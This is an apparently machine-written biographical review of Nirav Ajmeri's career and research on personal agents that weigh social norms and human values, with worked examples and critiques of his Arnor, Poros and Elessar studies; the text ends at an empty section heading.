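# Nirav Ajmeri: from a PhD at North Carolina State University to a research group in Bristol

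## His education and posts, and the ideas his work rests on

Nirav Ajmeri is a Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence at the University of Bristol. He designs software agents, which are programs that choose actions on behalf of a person or an organisation, and studies how they can take account of other people too. For example, when a phone chooses its own ringer mode during a meeting, its owner may want to hear a call, but her colleagues would prefer the phone to stay silent. He describes his aim as agents that support their users' decisions while considering social norms and human values. He worked in industrial software research in India before moving to North Carolina State University for a doctorate and a postdoctoral post.

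### Pune, Raleigh and Bristol

Ajmeri earned a Bachelor of Engineering in computer engineering at Sardar Vallabhbhai Patel Institute of Technology, under Gujarat University. From 2007 to 2012 he worked on requirements engineering in the Software Engineering Lab of the Tata Research Development and Design Centre in Pune, a division of the IT company Tata Consultancy Services. Requirements engineering is the part of a software project in which analysts work out what the customer needs the system to do.

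Requirements analysts are often not experts in the customer's business, and that knowledge is hard to get. In *K-gileRE*, a 2010 conference poster, Ajmeri, Kumar and colleagues complained that the usual methods make this worse by starting from scratch. These methods have steps for defining, analysing and checking requirements with the customer, but none for bringing in what people already know about the business.

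In *A Semantic and Collaborative Platform for Agile Requirements Evolution*, a workshop paper from the same year, Ajmeri, Sejpal and Ghaisas turned to social software, the web tools that communities use to write and comment together, for part of the solution. Such tools are easy to use, keep communication open and change in response to continual feedback. Ajmeri and his co-authors argued that these qualities are useful in agile projects, where teams revise their requirements in short rounds.

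The other part of the remedy was to write the knowledge down in a form that people can reuse. Ajmeri and Smita Ghaisas, his mentor at Tata, later wrote in *Knowledge-assisted Ontology-based Requirements Evolution* that the people on a project have to develop a common vocabulary, settle what each business concept means, work out how the concepts relate and reconcile their viewpoints. An ontology is a machine-readable record of such concepts and relations. In insurance, it might record that a claim refers to a policy and that a policy has a holder, and the analyst on the next insurance project could start from that record. The University of Bristol's *Our Publications* lists nine works by Ajmeri with Ghaisas, dated 2009 to 2013, one of which concerns the reuse of requirements in large insurance projects. Ajmeri's later research still involved asking stakeholders what they expect before anyone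 writes code, though the expectations became social ones.

In August 2012 Ajmeri moved to Raleigh, North Carolina, as a graduate research assistant to Munindar Singh. Singh had studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi and earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 1993, with a dissertation on actions, intentions and communication in multiagent systems, where several agents act and affect one another. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Singh joined North Carolina State in 1995 and became a full professor in 2003. He received the ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award in 2020 and is a fellow of four scientific societies, including the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

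North Carolina State University's *Multiagent Systems and Social AI Laboratory* page lists 37 doctoral graduates of Singh's laboratory up to November 2025, with Ajmeri as the 26th. The first, Jie Xing, defended a dissertation in 2001 on electronic commerce that treated dealings between businesses as commitments, and several more dissertations on commitments followed over the next decade. By the time Ajmeri was a student, the laboratory's research had broadened. Pradeep Murukannaiah, who became one of Ajmeri's regular co-authors, defended a dissertation on personal agents and privacy in 2016. Ajmeri applied the idea of commitments, which the laboratory had developed largely for business, to phones and location sharing.

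His assistantship has a gap between August 2017 and January 2018. In autumn 2017 he was an intern with the research team of the chief technology officer at HERE Technologies, the mapping company formerly known as Nokia Maps. The team worked on the privacy of trajectories. HERE Technologies (2021) defines a trajectory as a sequence of locations and times that resembles a path on a map, and notes that the linked points reveal more together than they do separately. An observer learns very little from one anonymous position on a motorway, but can come close to identifying a traveller from a path that leaves the same house each morning and ends at the same office, even after the name has been deleted.

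At the mapping company HERE, Ajmeri built systems that published this kind of data, answered queries about it and learned from it, in each case while protecting the people who produced it. Two patents probably came out of the internship. Patent Leaderboard lists both under the title "Dynamic mix zones", with Ajmeri, Raghavendran Balu, Bo Xu and Matei Stroila as the inventors. The first is a US patent issued to HERE in August 2019, and the second is from June 2020. In his dissertation, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, Ajmeri thanks his three co-inventors as his mentors at the company. In research on location privacy, a mix zone is an area in which devices stop reporting their positions and change their pseudonyms, so that an observer cannot match the devices that leave with those that entered.

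The records of his doctorate differ by a year. Singh dates his graduation to autumn 2018. The laboratory's page puts his defence in December 2018, and his defence slides, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics and Privacy-Aware Social Computing* (Ajmeri, 2018), carry the same month. But the dissertation's title page and copyright notice give 2019, and its title differs slightly from the one on the slides. He most likely earned the doctorate in 2018, then revised the dissertation and filed the final text early in 2019.

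He also received his master's degree in autumn 2018. The university awarded it for his written preliminary examination for the doctorate, which he had defended in November 2014. It was about how administrators create and maintain firewall rules, and its approach came from argumentation, the study of how reasons support and defeat one another.

From January 2019 to October 2020, Ajmeri stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher under Singh and Laurie Williams, who had served on his dissertation committee. His funding came from the university's Science of Security Lablet, a research centre co-directed by Singh and funded by the US National Security Agency. The centre had also supported his doctoral research, which may help explain why security and privacy appear so often in work otherwise about manners and ethics.

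He then moved to Bristol as a Lecturer, roughly the equivalent of an American assistant professor. Neither his own biography nor his university profile gives the month he started. Singh dates the end of his postdoctoral post to October 2020, and the University of Bristol lists him as teaching artificial intelligence and applied data science in 2020/21, which suggests he started during that academic year. Neither page dates his promotion to Senior Lecturer. ART-AI's *Recording of ‘Ethics in Multiagent Systems’ with Nirav Ajmeri*, from a seminar he gave at the University of Bath on 17 February 2023, still introduces him as a Lecturer, so the promotion presumably came later. He now leads a research group that focuses on ethical multiagent systems, according to the University of Bristol's *Welcome to Social AI and Multi-Agent Systems Research at Bristol* page.

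### Agents, norms and values

Ajmeri's own example of the phone in the meeting introduces most of his terms. The owner, here called Alice, has a program on her phone that sets the ringer to loud, silent or vibrate. This program is an agent because it chooses an action for her. If her friend Bob also has such a program, and his can signal to hers that a call is urgent, the two programs form a multiagent system.

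A sociotechnical system includes software agents, the people who use them, their employer and the rules they live by. In the abstract of his Bath seminar, Ajmeri lists its parts as people and organisations, which he calls principals; the agents that help them; and resources such as data and sensors. He considers the wider system because he thinks ethics arises between parties. In his account, ethics combines one party's concern for another with a notion of justice, and a designer who looks only at one program and its user will find neither.

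A stakeholder is anyone an agent affects. Alice is the primary stakeholder of her phone's agent because it acts for her. Bob is a secondary stakeholder, and so are Charlie and Dave, the coworkers at the table, who don't use the phone but have to hear it. Ajmeri calls an agent that weighs all these people's expectations a socially intelligent personal agent, or SIPA.

Those expectations take the form of norms. A norm, in this work, is a social expectation that one party owes to another under stated conditions. Ajmeri uses a notation that Singh published in 2013:

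N(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)

The subject is the party who owes something and the object is the party to whom they owe it. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force. The consequent is the state of affairs that decides whether the subject has satisfied the norm or violated it. With C for commitment, Alice's duty to her colleagues reads:

C(phone-user, coworker, place = meeting, ring = silent)

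While Alice is at her desk, the antecedent is false, so the commitment has no force and her phone may ring loudly. When she walks into the meeting room, the antecedent becomes true, and she is now committed to her coworkers to keep her phone silent. If the ringer is on silent when Bob calls, she satisfies the commitment, and if it is on loud, she violates it. Under this formula, vibrating is also a violation. Elsewhere, the dissertation has a more lenient version with "silent or vibrate" as its last term, and a programmer has to choose between the two before the agent can act.

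An ordinary rule such as "phones must be silent in meetings" doesn't name the object, the person to whom the duty is owed. Naming the object shows who is accountable to whom. Under this norm, Alice is accountable to Charlie and Dave for the noise, but not to a stranger in the corridor. Naming the object also allows one person to owe different things to different people at the same time.

Singh's scheme has five types of norm, and Ajmeri's dissertation relies mainly on two of them, commitments and prohibitions. A prohibition has the same four places as a commitment, but its consequent is what the subject must *not* bring about. In the dissertation's example, a proctor forbids students to answer calls in an examination hall. The formula has ring = silent as the consequent, which taken literally would forbid silence. This is evidently a slip, since the sentence beside it gives the right meaning,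 but it shows how easily the two types get mixed up. Two other types are authorisations, which permit something, and powers, which let one party change another's situation.

The fifth type is the sanction, a reaction to someone's keeping or breaking a norm. Sanctions can be positive, negative or neutral, and most of those in Ajmeri's examples are mild. Here is the one that awaits Alice if her phone goes off, with ∧ standing for "and":

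S(phone-user, coworker, place = meeting ∧ ring = loud, feedback = scowl)

An agent can learn a norm by being told it outright or by inferring it from how others react to its actions, such as with a scowl. If enough agents learn in the second way, a norm can spread through a population without anyone imposing it, a process known as norm emergence.

Norms by themselves don't settle what the phone should do, because they conflict. Alice also has a commitment to people who call her:

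C(phone-user, caller, call, ring = loud)

When Bob rings during the meeting, the conditions for both commitments are met. No ringer mode satisfies both, so Alice will break one of them whatever the agent does.

A value is something a person considers worth pursuing, such as privacy, security or pleasure. Ajmeri draws on the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, who held that people in most societies share much the same values, and he adds that individuals rank them differently. A norm requires or forbids an action, and a value gives people a reason to follow it. Answering an urgent call in a meeting may promote the caller's safety, but it reduces the privacy of everyone at the table. Ajmeri considers privacy an ethical value that includes being left alone as well as secrecy. A loud ring therefore intrudes on people who could reasonably expect not to be disturbed, even if they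 overhear nothing.

Once an agent has estimated how each option affects each stakeholder, it still needs a rule for combining the estimates. The obvious rule is to add them up. Another is maximin, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which chooses the option where the worst-off person fares best. The two rules can disagree, as they do with these invented scores for a casual call from Bob.

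| Option | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring loudly | 1 | 4 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Stay silent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Adding the scores favours the loud ring, because Bob's gain outweighs Charlie's annoyance. Maximin favours silence, since nobody then does worse than 0. In a variant of the example, Ajmeri supposes that Bob has been in a car accident and needs help. If Bob's score is now 10 when the phone rings and −10 when it doesn't, maximin also favours the loud ring, because silence would leave him at −10 and the loud ring leaves no one below −2.

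The table also shows a drawback of the rule. Because it uses only the lowest score in each row, in the casual case it gives up a higher total to spare one person a nuisance, and it would do the same if Bob stood to gain 40 instead of 4. It also depends on being able to compare Bob's scores with Charlie's, which is hard for a phone to do. Ajmeri's 2018 defence slides already reported how the worst-off stakeholder fared, as one measure among several. Rawls appeared in a paper's title in 2025, when Ajmeri published work on Rawlsian ethics and fairness with Jessica Woodgate and Paul Marshall at Bristol.

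## Doctoral work: personal agents that consider other people

In his dissertation, Ajmeri argues that developers can build personal agents that treat everyone they affect ethically and respect their privacy. To do so, developers have to model the norms, social context and values involved. He developed a method for each. Arnor helps developers write norms into an agent, Poros lets agents explain the context in which they broke a norm, and Yumbo chooses an action when people's values conflict.

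Singh chaired the dissertation committee, whose other members were Jon Doyle, William Enck, Jessica Staddon and Laurie Williams. The US Department of Defense funded the research through the Science of Security Lablet and a second centre at the university, the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences. Murukannaiah and Hui Guo, another of Singh's doctoral students, worked with Ajmeri on all three methods.

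Ajmeri wanted to improve social experience, which he defines as the collective experience an agent delivers to its primary and secondary stakeholders. When Bob calls during Alice's meeting, a SIPA therefore has to weigh several effects. A loud ring may draw nasty looks, and if Alice answers, her coworkers overhear the conversation. But if Bob is calling after a car accident and the phone stays silent, he may trust her less.

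### Arnor: a method for developers

Arnor is a procedure for someone about to write a personal agent. Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2017), in *Arnor*, based it on Tropos, an established design method in which developers map out the people around a system with their goals and plans. Arnor has four steps:

1. **Goals.** The developer lists the stakeholders, including people who will never use the program, and what each of them wants. Alice wants to be reachable and also to work uninterrupted, while her coworkers want peace. The developer then matches plans to goals. For example, a loud ringer makes Alice reachable.
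2. **Context.** The developer notes where each goal matters and where goals collide. Being reachable conflicts with not annoying the neighbours in a meeting or a theatre.
3. **Social expectations.** The developer writes down the norms and sanctions in Singh's notation, looks for conflicts between them and ranks the conflicting norms. In a meeting, the commitment to coworkers might outrank the commitment to a friend who calls.
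4. **Social experience.** The developer considers how people's actions affect these expectations over time, as when someone answers every call in every meeting, and makes the agent favour actions that improve the collective experience.

The last step is much less definite than the others. Ajmeri and his co-authors suggest that an agent could weigh arguments for and against an action, but they leave the details to the developer.

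Thirty students on a graduate computer science course took part in a six-week study comparing Arnor with Xipho, for course credit. Xipho, which Murukannaiah and Singh had published in 2014, adds context to Tropos but has no step for norms. The researchers split the students into two groups with similar skills, one for each method, and gave each group its own message board so that the two groups wouldn't exchange advice. After a practice phase, every student designed and programmed a ringer agent.

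The Arnor group needed 13.27 hours on average, about a quarter less than the Xipho group's 17.72. The researchers also calculated effort by multiplying the hours in each work session by the student's difficulty rating, from 1 to 7. This came to 61.54 for Arnor and 96.6 for Xipho. Since effort includes the hours, it partly repeats the first result. The paper gives no significance test for either figure.

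Ajmeri and colleagues had also expected Arnor to produce better models, meaning more complete and correct accounts of what the agent must do, but they found no significant difference. In their discussion, they nevertheless credit Arnor with agents "of higher quality". The closest support is in the finished code, where the features for adapting to new circumstances were 100% correct in the Arnor group and 95% correct in the Xipho group. Both groups had implemented 80% of the features required.

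The researchers then ran the students' agents through four simulated meetings. In the first the norms stayed fixed, in the second the commitment to silence expired, in the third all but two people left, and in the fourth the coworkers gradually stopped minding the noise. Agents built with Arnor drew fewer sanctions than those built with Xipho in the first three meetings, but in the fourth they adapted a little more slowly and drew slightly more. Both kinds of agent complied with norms about equally often.

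The study gives decent evidence that Arnor speeds up the work and weaker evidence that it produces better agents. Ajmeri and his co-authors acknowledge that they tested only one kind of agent in a limited set of scenarios. They add that the ringers mostly reflected the students' attitudes to privacy, when they should reflect those of their users.

### Poros: agents that explain themselves

People often break norms for good reasons. If Alice takes a call in a meeting and explains that her father is ill, her coworkers may excuse her and learn that the rule against taking calls has an exception for emergencies. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, built agents that can give such explanations and respond to them in the same way.

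A Poros agent keeps a history of past calls, including the circumstances of each, what the agent did and how others reacted. When a new call comes in, it uses this history to predict which action will give the best social experience. If it lets the phone ring during a meeting, it tells the other agents in the room what they couldn't observe, such as who is calling and how urgent the call is. Each of those agents works out what it would have done in the same situation. If it would also have let the phone ring, it accepts the ring, and otherwise it sanctions the first agent. All of them record the episode, so over many calls "ignore calls in meetings" can become "ignore calls in meetings unless they are urgent".

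For Poros, Ajmeri and his co-authors turned social experience into a number, a weighted sum of the payoffs to the stakeholders. These are their payoffs for a friend's call during a meeting, before any explanation, with the sum at equal weights:

| Call | Response | Alice | Bob | Neighbour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Casual | Ignore | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
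| Urgent | Answer | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Urgent | Ignore | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The agent should therefore ignore the casual call and answer the urgent one.

The researchers simulated societies of 250 and 1,000 agents that moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room and called one another. They compared Poros with two simpler kinds of agent. Fixed agents followed preset norms and tossed a coin when the norms conflicted. Sanctioning agents learned from other agents' reactions but gave no reasons. Besides social experience, the researchers measured social cohesion, the proportion of agents that perceived actions as complying with the norms. The ranges below cover four networks, large and small, with dense or sparse connections:

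| Agents | Social cohesion | Social experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 52.1–52.7% | 0.53–0.56 |
| Sanctioning | 61.2–63.7% | 1.11–1.22 |
| Poros | 82.0–83.2% | 2.14–2.19 |

The paper describes these experience scores as averages over the stakeholders, but a score of 2.19 must be closer to a sum over the caller, the person called and the neighbours, because no single payoff is higher than 1.

Agents in these societies weighted everyone's payoffs equally. When Ajmeri and colleagues made the agents selfish, with most of the weight on their own payoffs, the results barely changed. In a "considerate" society, where agents weighted their neighbours' payoffs above their own, cohesion among Poros agents fell to 48.4% and social experience to −0.14. Sanctioning agents did worse, at 41.3% and −0.33. The researchers attribute these results to considerate agents ignoring calls they should have answered.

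The payoffs for the meeting show how an agent can pay too much attention to bystanders. The paper doesn't give the weights, but if the neighbour's payoff counted double, answering the urgent call would score 0 and ignoring it would score 0.5. The agent would then ignore the call, and Bob couldn't reach Alice after his accident.

The gain in social experience over the Sanctioning agents needs a closer look, because the researchers scored the neighbours of Poros agents with a different payoff table. For the other agents, a neighbour's payoff depends only on the place and the response, so an answered call in a meeting always costs the neighbour 1. For Poros agents, it also depends on what the neighbour expects after hearing the context, so a neighbour who would also have answered the call gets +1. Answering Bob's urgent call in the same meeting is then worth 3 in total instead of 1, although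 nobody has behaved differently.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If both kinds of agent answer every call, calls are spread evenly over the five places, and Poros neighbours always accept the explanation, the neighbour's average payoff is −0.13 under the first table and 0.87 under the second. The difference of 1.00 falls within the range reported for the advantage of Poros over Sanctioning agents, 0.92 to 1.03.

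So the change of table alone could produce a gain of the size reported. Its real share of the gain is probably smaller, since cohesion of 82 to 83% means that some agents still objected. People plausibly mind an interruption less once they know the reason, but the researchers built that assumption into the payoffs, so the simulation can't be evidence for it. Scoring every society with both tables would show how much better the Poros agents actually behaved.

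The cohesion figures don't depend as directly on the payoffs, but the two societies still judge by different standards, since Sanctioning agents apply the preset norms and Poros agents take the explanation into account. The rise in cohesion shows that explanations increased agreement among agents programmed to consider them.

Ajmeri and his co-authors acknowledge that they tested Poros only in simulation and that its agents always reveal their context, which could itself harm privacy. They suggest that future agents might tell white lies. For instance, Bob could say that his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehabilitation.

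In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) later tested agents that withheld some of their reasons. In a simulated pandemic, 200 agents decided whether to wear masks and justified their choices to one another. Agents that shared all their private information scored 0.59 for social experience, while those that revealed private facts only when these related to their own or the listener's values withheld a quarter of the information and scored 0.70. However, Tzeng and colleagues assumed that each agent could tell what the others valued.

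### Yumbo: choosing between people's values

Even if a Poros agent achieves a high total, one person may do badly. With Yumbo, Ajmeri tried to balance the needs of the user and the other stakeholders. He still called it Ainur in his defence slides, and he and his co-authors later published a version as Elessar.

His main example is an imaginary location-sharing app called Pichu. Frank, a high school student, enjoys posting where he is and the recognition he gets for it, and he has promised to keep his mother, Grace, informed. He goes to Giordano's, a pizzeria in Chicago, with his uncle Harold, an intelligence analyst who values privacy. If Pichu posts that they are there together, it also reveals Harold's location. Pichu can share the post with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

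To choose, Yumbo uses VIKOR, a method that Opricovic and Tzeng described in 2004 for decisions with several criteria. Each criterion x is one value held by one person, such as Harold's privacy, and has a weight wₓ. The score fₓ(y) states how well option y serves that criterion, and bestₓ and worstₓ are the highest and lowest scores that any option gets on it. VIKOR then calculates three numbers for each option, and lower is better for all of them:

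S(y) = Σₓ wₓ · (bestₓ − fₓ(y)) / (bestₓ − worstₓ)

R(y) = maxₓ [wₓ · (bestₓ − fₓ(y)) / (bestₓ − worstₓ)]

Q(y) = k · (S(y) − min S) / (max S − min S) + (1 − k) · (R(y) − min R) / (max R − min R)

S is the sum of the option's shortfalls on all the criteria, and R is the largest single shortfall. Q combines the two, with k setting the balance between the group and the individual. Ajmeri sets k at 0.5. If all the options score the same on a criterion, that criterion contributes nothing.

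In the pizzeria, Frank and Harold each have four values, which makes eight criteria. Four of them score 5 under every option and drop out. Harold's privacy has a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1:

| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's safety | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Common friends | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
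| Grace only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Sharing with everyone gives Frank the highest scores for pleasure and recognition. His safety is halfway between its best and worst scores, a shortfall of 0.5. Harold's privacy is at its worst, a shortfall of 1, or 3 after weighting, so S = 3.5 and R = 3. Sharing with common friends gives S = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 3 = 4 and R = 3. Sharing only with Grace gives Frank a shortfall of 1 on each of his three values, so S = 3 and R = 1.

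S therefore runs from 3 to 4 and R from 1 to 3. For sharing with everyone, Q = 0.5 × 0.5/1 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Sharing with Grace only is best on all three measures, so Pichu tells only Frank's mother. The dissertation's table has 0.4 and 0.3 as the second and third values of S, evidently slips for 4 and 3, because the table's values of Q follow only from the larger numbers.

The result depends heavily on the weight of 3 for Harold's privacy, so Pichu can protect him only if it has information about how strongly he feels. VIKOR rescales every criterion, so before weighting, Harold's 15 for privacy counts no more than Frank's 10 for pleasure. With a weight of 2 for Harold's privacy, sharing with everyone and sharing with Grace only would tie at Q = 0.5. If all the weights were equal, the three options would tie on R and sharing with everyone would have the lowest S.

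R also differs from maximin, the rule of favouring the worst-off person. R measures the largest loss on any one value, compared with the best available option, while maximin depends on how well each person fares overall. Whether Yumbo helps the worst-off person therefore needs to be tested.

To get realistic preferences, Ajmeri surveyed 58 students on a computer science course. They answered questions about their attitudes to privacy and then chose how widely to share their location in eight situations, including a graduation ceremony, a hurricane and a visit to a bar with a fake ID. They chose first knowing only the place and their companions, then again after reading which values each choice would promote or harm. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reports that 81% of the respondents were men.

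He then simulated 580 agents, ten for each student, and compared Yumbo with three other ways of choosing. One followed only the user's preferences, another chose the most private option that any stakeholder preferred, and the third went with the majority. "Best" and "worst" in the results are the experiences of the best-off and worst-off person in an interaction, averaged over the simulation. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between them.

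| Strategy | Mean | Best | Worst | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumbo | 1.361 | 1.715 | 0.767 | 1.05 |
| User's preference | 1.286 | 1.789 | 0.579 | 0.83 |
| Most private option | 1.106 | 1.721 | 0.472 | 0.80 |
| Majority | 1.339 | 1.836 | 0.570 | 0.78 |

Yumbo's clearest success is with the worst-off person, whose score was about a third higher than under the next-best strategy. Its mean score was less than 2% higher than that of majority voting. The fairness score adds little because it follows from the two columns before it, and a strategy can raise it by making the best-off person worse off. Yumbo's fairness score is partly due to this, since the best-off person scored lower under Yumbo than under any of the other three strategies.

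Ajmeri had predicted that Yumbo would also have the highest best score. He lists this among the predictions the experiment supported, although the table contradicts it and he writes that Yumbo's best score was not the largest. He probably meant the prediction about the worst-off, which is missing from the list but is supported by the results.

He repeated the simulation with societies whose members were mostly cautious, mostly pragmatic or mostly casual about privacy. Yumbo did best for the worst-off person in each. In the cautious society, that person scored 1.233 under Yumbo and 1.007 under majority voting, but the mean score was slightly lower under Yumbo, at 1.535 against 1.551.

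Ajmeri acknowledges that these results come from simulation, that people's accounts of their own attitudes are unreliable and that his students may not represent the wider population. The extra societies only partly deal with the last problem, because he built them from the same 58 people's answers. In his defence slides, he adds that the agents faced a limited set of predetermined situations and had few actions to choose from. The agents were also given their users' preferences as numbers, which an app on a real phone would first have to obtain.

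## Postdoctoral work, lasting collaborations and service to the field

The Science of Security Lablet funded Ajmeri's postdoctoral work. He continued his research in Singh's laboratory on ethics in agents, and also worked with the Realsearch group of Laurie Williams, who studies software engineering and security.

Desen, which Ajmeri published with Özgür Kafalı and Singh in a software engineering journal in January 2020, combines the two strands. It is about specifying sociotechnical systems through "regulation and control". A control is technical, as when a hospital's software blocks access to a patient's file. Regulation works through norms, which people can break but must then account for breaking. Blocking access protects the patient's privacy, but it also stops a doctor who needs the file in an emergency. Under a norm, the doctor can open the file and explain why afterwards.

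Kafalı had been a postdoctoral researcher in Singh's laboratory. He, Ajmeri and Singh had already written Revani (2016), on checking and revising privacy norms, and Kont (2017), on tradeoffs between norms. In his dissertation, Ajmeri names Kafalı among the people who helped him learn to formalise such problems.

### Elessar

Elessar is the published version of Yumbo, the dissertation's method for choosing between people's values. Ajmeri presented it with Hui Guo, Murukannaiah and Singh at the 2020 International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), the main conference in his field. In 2021, Guo completed a doctorate under Singh on extracting and analysing stories from text.

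Like a Yumbo agent, an Elessar agent ranks options by S (the total shortfall), R (the largest single shortfall) and Q (the two combined). Lower scores are better. In the new example, Frank meets his privacy-minded uncle Harold in Times Square, and an app called Gimli decides who should know about it. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and recognition have weights of 2 each, and everything else has a weight of 1.

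| Share with | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

No single option is best on all three measures here, unlike in the dissertation's pizzeria example. Sharing with everyone has the lowest S because Frank enjoys it so much, while telling only Grace has the lowest R because it spares Harold. Telling only Grace also does best on Q.

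Ajmeri and colleagues also specify what the agent does when the result is close. It takes the option with the lowest Q if that option leads by at least a threshold, h, or is also best on S and R. Otherwise, it may take any option whose Q is within h of the lowest. They suggest that h should reflect the user's attitude to risk, but they don't give it a value in the example, where it could change the decision. Telling only Grace leads by 0.33, so Gimli does that if h is 0.2, but if h is 0.4, sharing with everyone also qualifies, and Gimli may publish Harold's location because Frank is relaxed about risk.

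For the test, the researchers repeated the dissertation's simulation but changed the scoring. Scores for a value could now be negative. For example, one student's scores for a visit to a drug rehabilitation centre include −0.5 for recognition. The researchers also measured fairness over a period of time instead of a single interaction. These are the results for a society with mixed attitudes to privacy:

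| Strategy | Mean | Best | Worst | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| User's preference | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most private option | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

The worst-off person's score was only half as far below zero under Elessar as under the next-best strategy. The best-off person scored 3.071, almost the same as the 3.075 under majority voting. This is the main improvement on the dissertation's results, where Yumbo was fairer partly because it made the best-off person worse off. But the result isn't independent confirmation, since the preferences came from the same small group of students.

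Always choosing the most private option gave the worst-off person the worst result, even in a society of mostly cautious people, where that person scored −1.793. This is probably because secrecy can also harm people. Someone stuck in a hurricane, one of the settings in the survey, is safer if others know where they are.

The paper's discussion mistakenly gives majority voting the highest mean score in the same cautious society. That was true in the dissertation, but in the new results Elessar scored 1.253 and majority voting 1.200. Majority voting scored higher only in the society of people who were casual about privacy, by 1.387 to 1.383.

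Ajmeri and his co-authors end by warning that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, a problem that a better formula can't solve. If Frank's agent gives extra weight to whoever claims to care most, other people's agents have a reason to exaggerate. The researchers suggest that society would need further safeguards, including sanctions and something like guilt.

### Ethics as a matter of relations

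A second paper from the same conference, *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah et al., 2020), addresses the need for such safeguards. It argues that research on AI ethics focused on too small a unit. The paper won the best paper award in the conference's Blue Sky track, which is for ideas about where research should go. Murukannaiah, who had by then moved to Delft University of Technology, wrote it with Ajmeri, Singh and his Delft colleague Catholijn Jonker.

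They criticized two popular kinds of research. One studies what a single machine should do in a dilemma, such as when a self-driving car must hit one of two people. The other studies whether a single algorithm makes biased decisions. Both examine one party at a time, so they miss what happens between parties.

An agent may fail to follow a decent instruction, or it may faithfully follow a bad one. Making the agent more obedient addresses only the first problem. To address the second, the surrounding system must give other people some way to object, hold the owner to account or prevent the action.

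Murukannaiah and his co-authors therefore want designers to specify an "ethical posture" at two levels. An individual posture governs how an agent responds to the preferences of the people it affects, and a systemic posture governs how the whole system treats its stakeholders. A systemic posture might be utilitarian, aiming for the greatest total welfare, or egalitarian, aiming for the smallest disparity between people. The two postures can conflict, as when a selfish user joins a system with egalitarian rules.

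Their egalitarian stance isn't quite Rawls's. Suppose one policy gives two people scores of 1 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 5. The first has no disparity, but the second is better under maximin because the worse-off person gets 2 rather than 1. In *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, a set of slides from May 2019 based on work with Ajmeri and Amit Chopra, Singh blurs this difference by describing maximin as reducing the gap between best and worst.

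Most of *New Foundations* lists things researchers would have to build. One is a tool that could check a system for bias in advance. It could reveal, for example, that a phone ringer always puts safety before privacy and so rings loudly for every call from the family. A simulation could then show how often this ringer would annoy people if its owner spent all week in meetings. The paper also recommends that stakeholders negotiate a system's rules by exchanging complete proposals, with each person judging a proposal by the values it would serve.

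Consent is another gap. Harold's consent could make it acceptable to post his location, but legal scholars disagree about what consent is. Harold's phone could send his consent to Frank's if consent is an act of communication, but Frank's agent has to infer it if consent is a choice in Harold's mind. Courts usually consider consent after something has gone wrong, whereas an agent has to decide beforehand.

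The proposal on learning people's values is in tension with Elessar, which three of the proposal's four authors presented at the same conference. Elessar took its preferences from a survey about imagined situations, but Murukannaiah and colleagues argue that asking people directly is probably futile. They cite a 2018 experiment in which answers to hypothetical dilemmas failed to predict real behaviour, and would have agents watch what people do and how others react. Values also change with circumstances. A visually impaired traveller might let an agent send photographs of the surroundings to friends when alone, but prefer privacy when a trusted friend is there.

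A deeper problem is that agents may correctly learn people's values when those values are bad. Singh's slides define a sociotechnical system as ethical at a given time, for a given set of value preferences, if its outcomes align with those preferences. He calls this position relativist. Taylor Olson of Northwestern University objects to building ethical AI with purely empirical methods like this. Olson argues that an agent should grasp some basic moral norms without relying on other people's testimony and feedback, because otherwise its outputs are ethical only if its inputs happen to be good. The agent still needs that evidence to keep up with changing social norms.

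Olson objects to norm-learning systems in general, but the objection also applies to Singh's definition. If everyone in an office, including the cleaners, has come to believe that the cleaners' privacy doesn't count, then a system that ignores their privacy matches everyone's preferences and is ethical by this definition.

Singh's account partly addresses this. He expects stakeholders to keep revising their norms, and he wants people who break a norm to have a chance to explain themselves, which may lead others to reconsider it. That helps when someone complains, but in the imagined office no one does. Maximin also offers some protection, because designers choose it in advance instead of learning it from behaviour. But the agent applies it to scores based on people's own preferences, so it won't protect the cleaners' privacy if they give that privacy no weight.

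Ajmeri returned to the problem in Bristol with his doctoral student Jessica Woodgate. In *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) still evaluate outcomes by the values of the people involved, but they note that a system may get those values wrong or that its norms may conflict. They call for consistent responses to dilemmas that involve several users, which moves towards Olson's guard rails but does not ensure that the responses are right.

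### Working with North Carolina from Bristol

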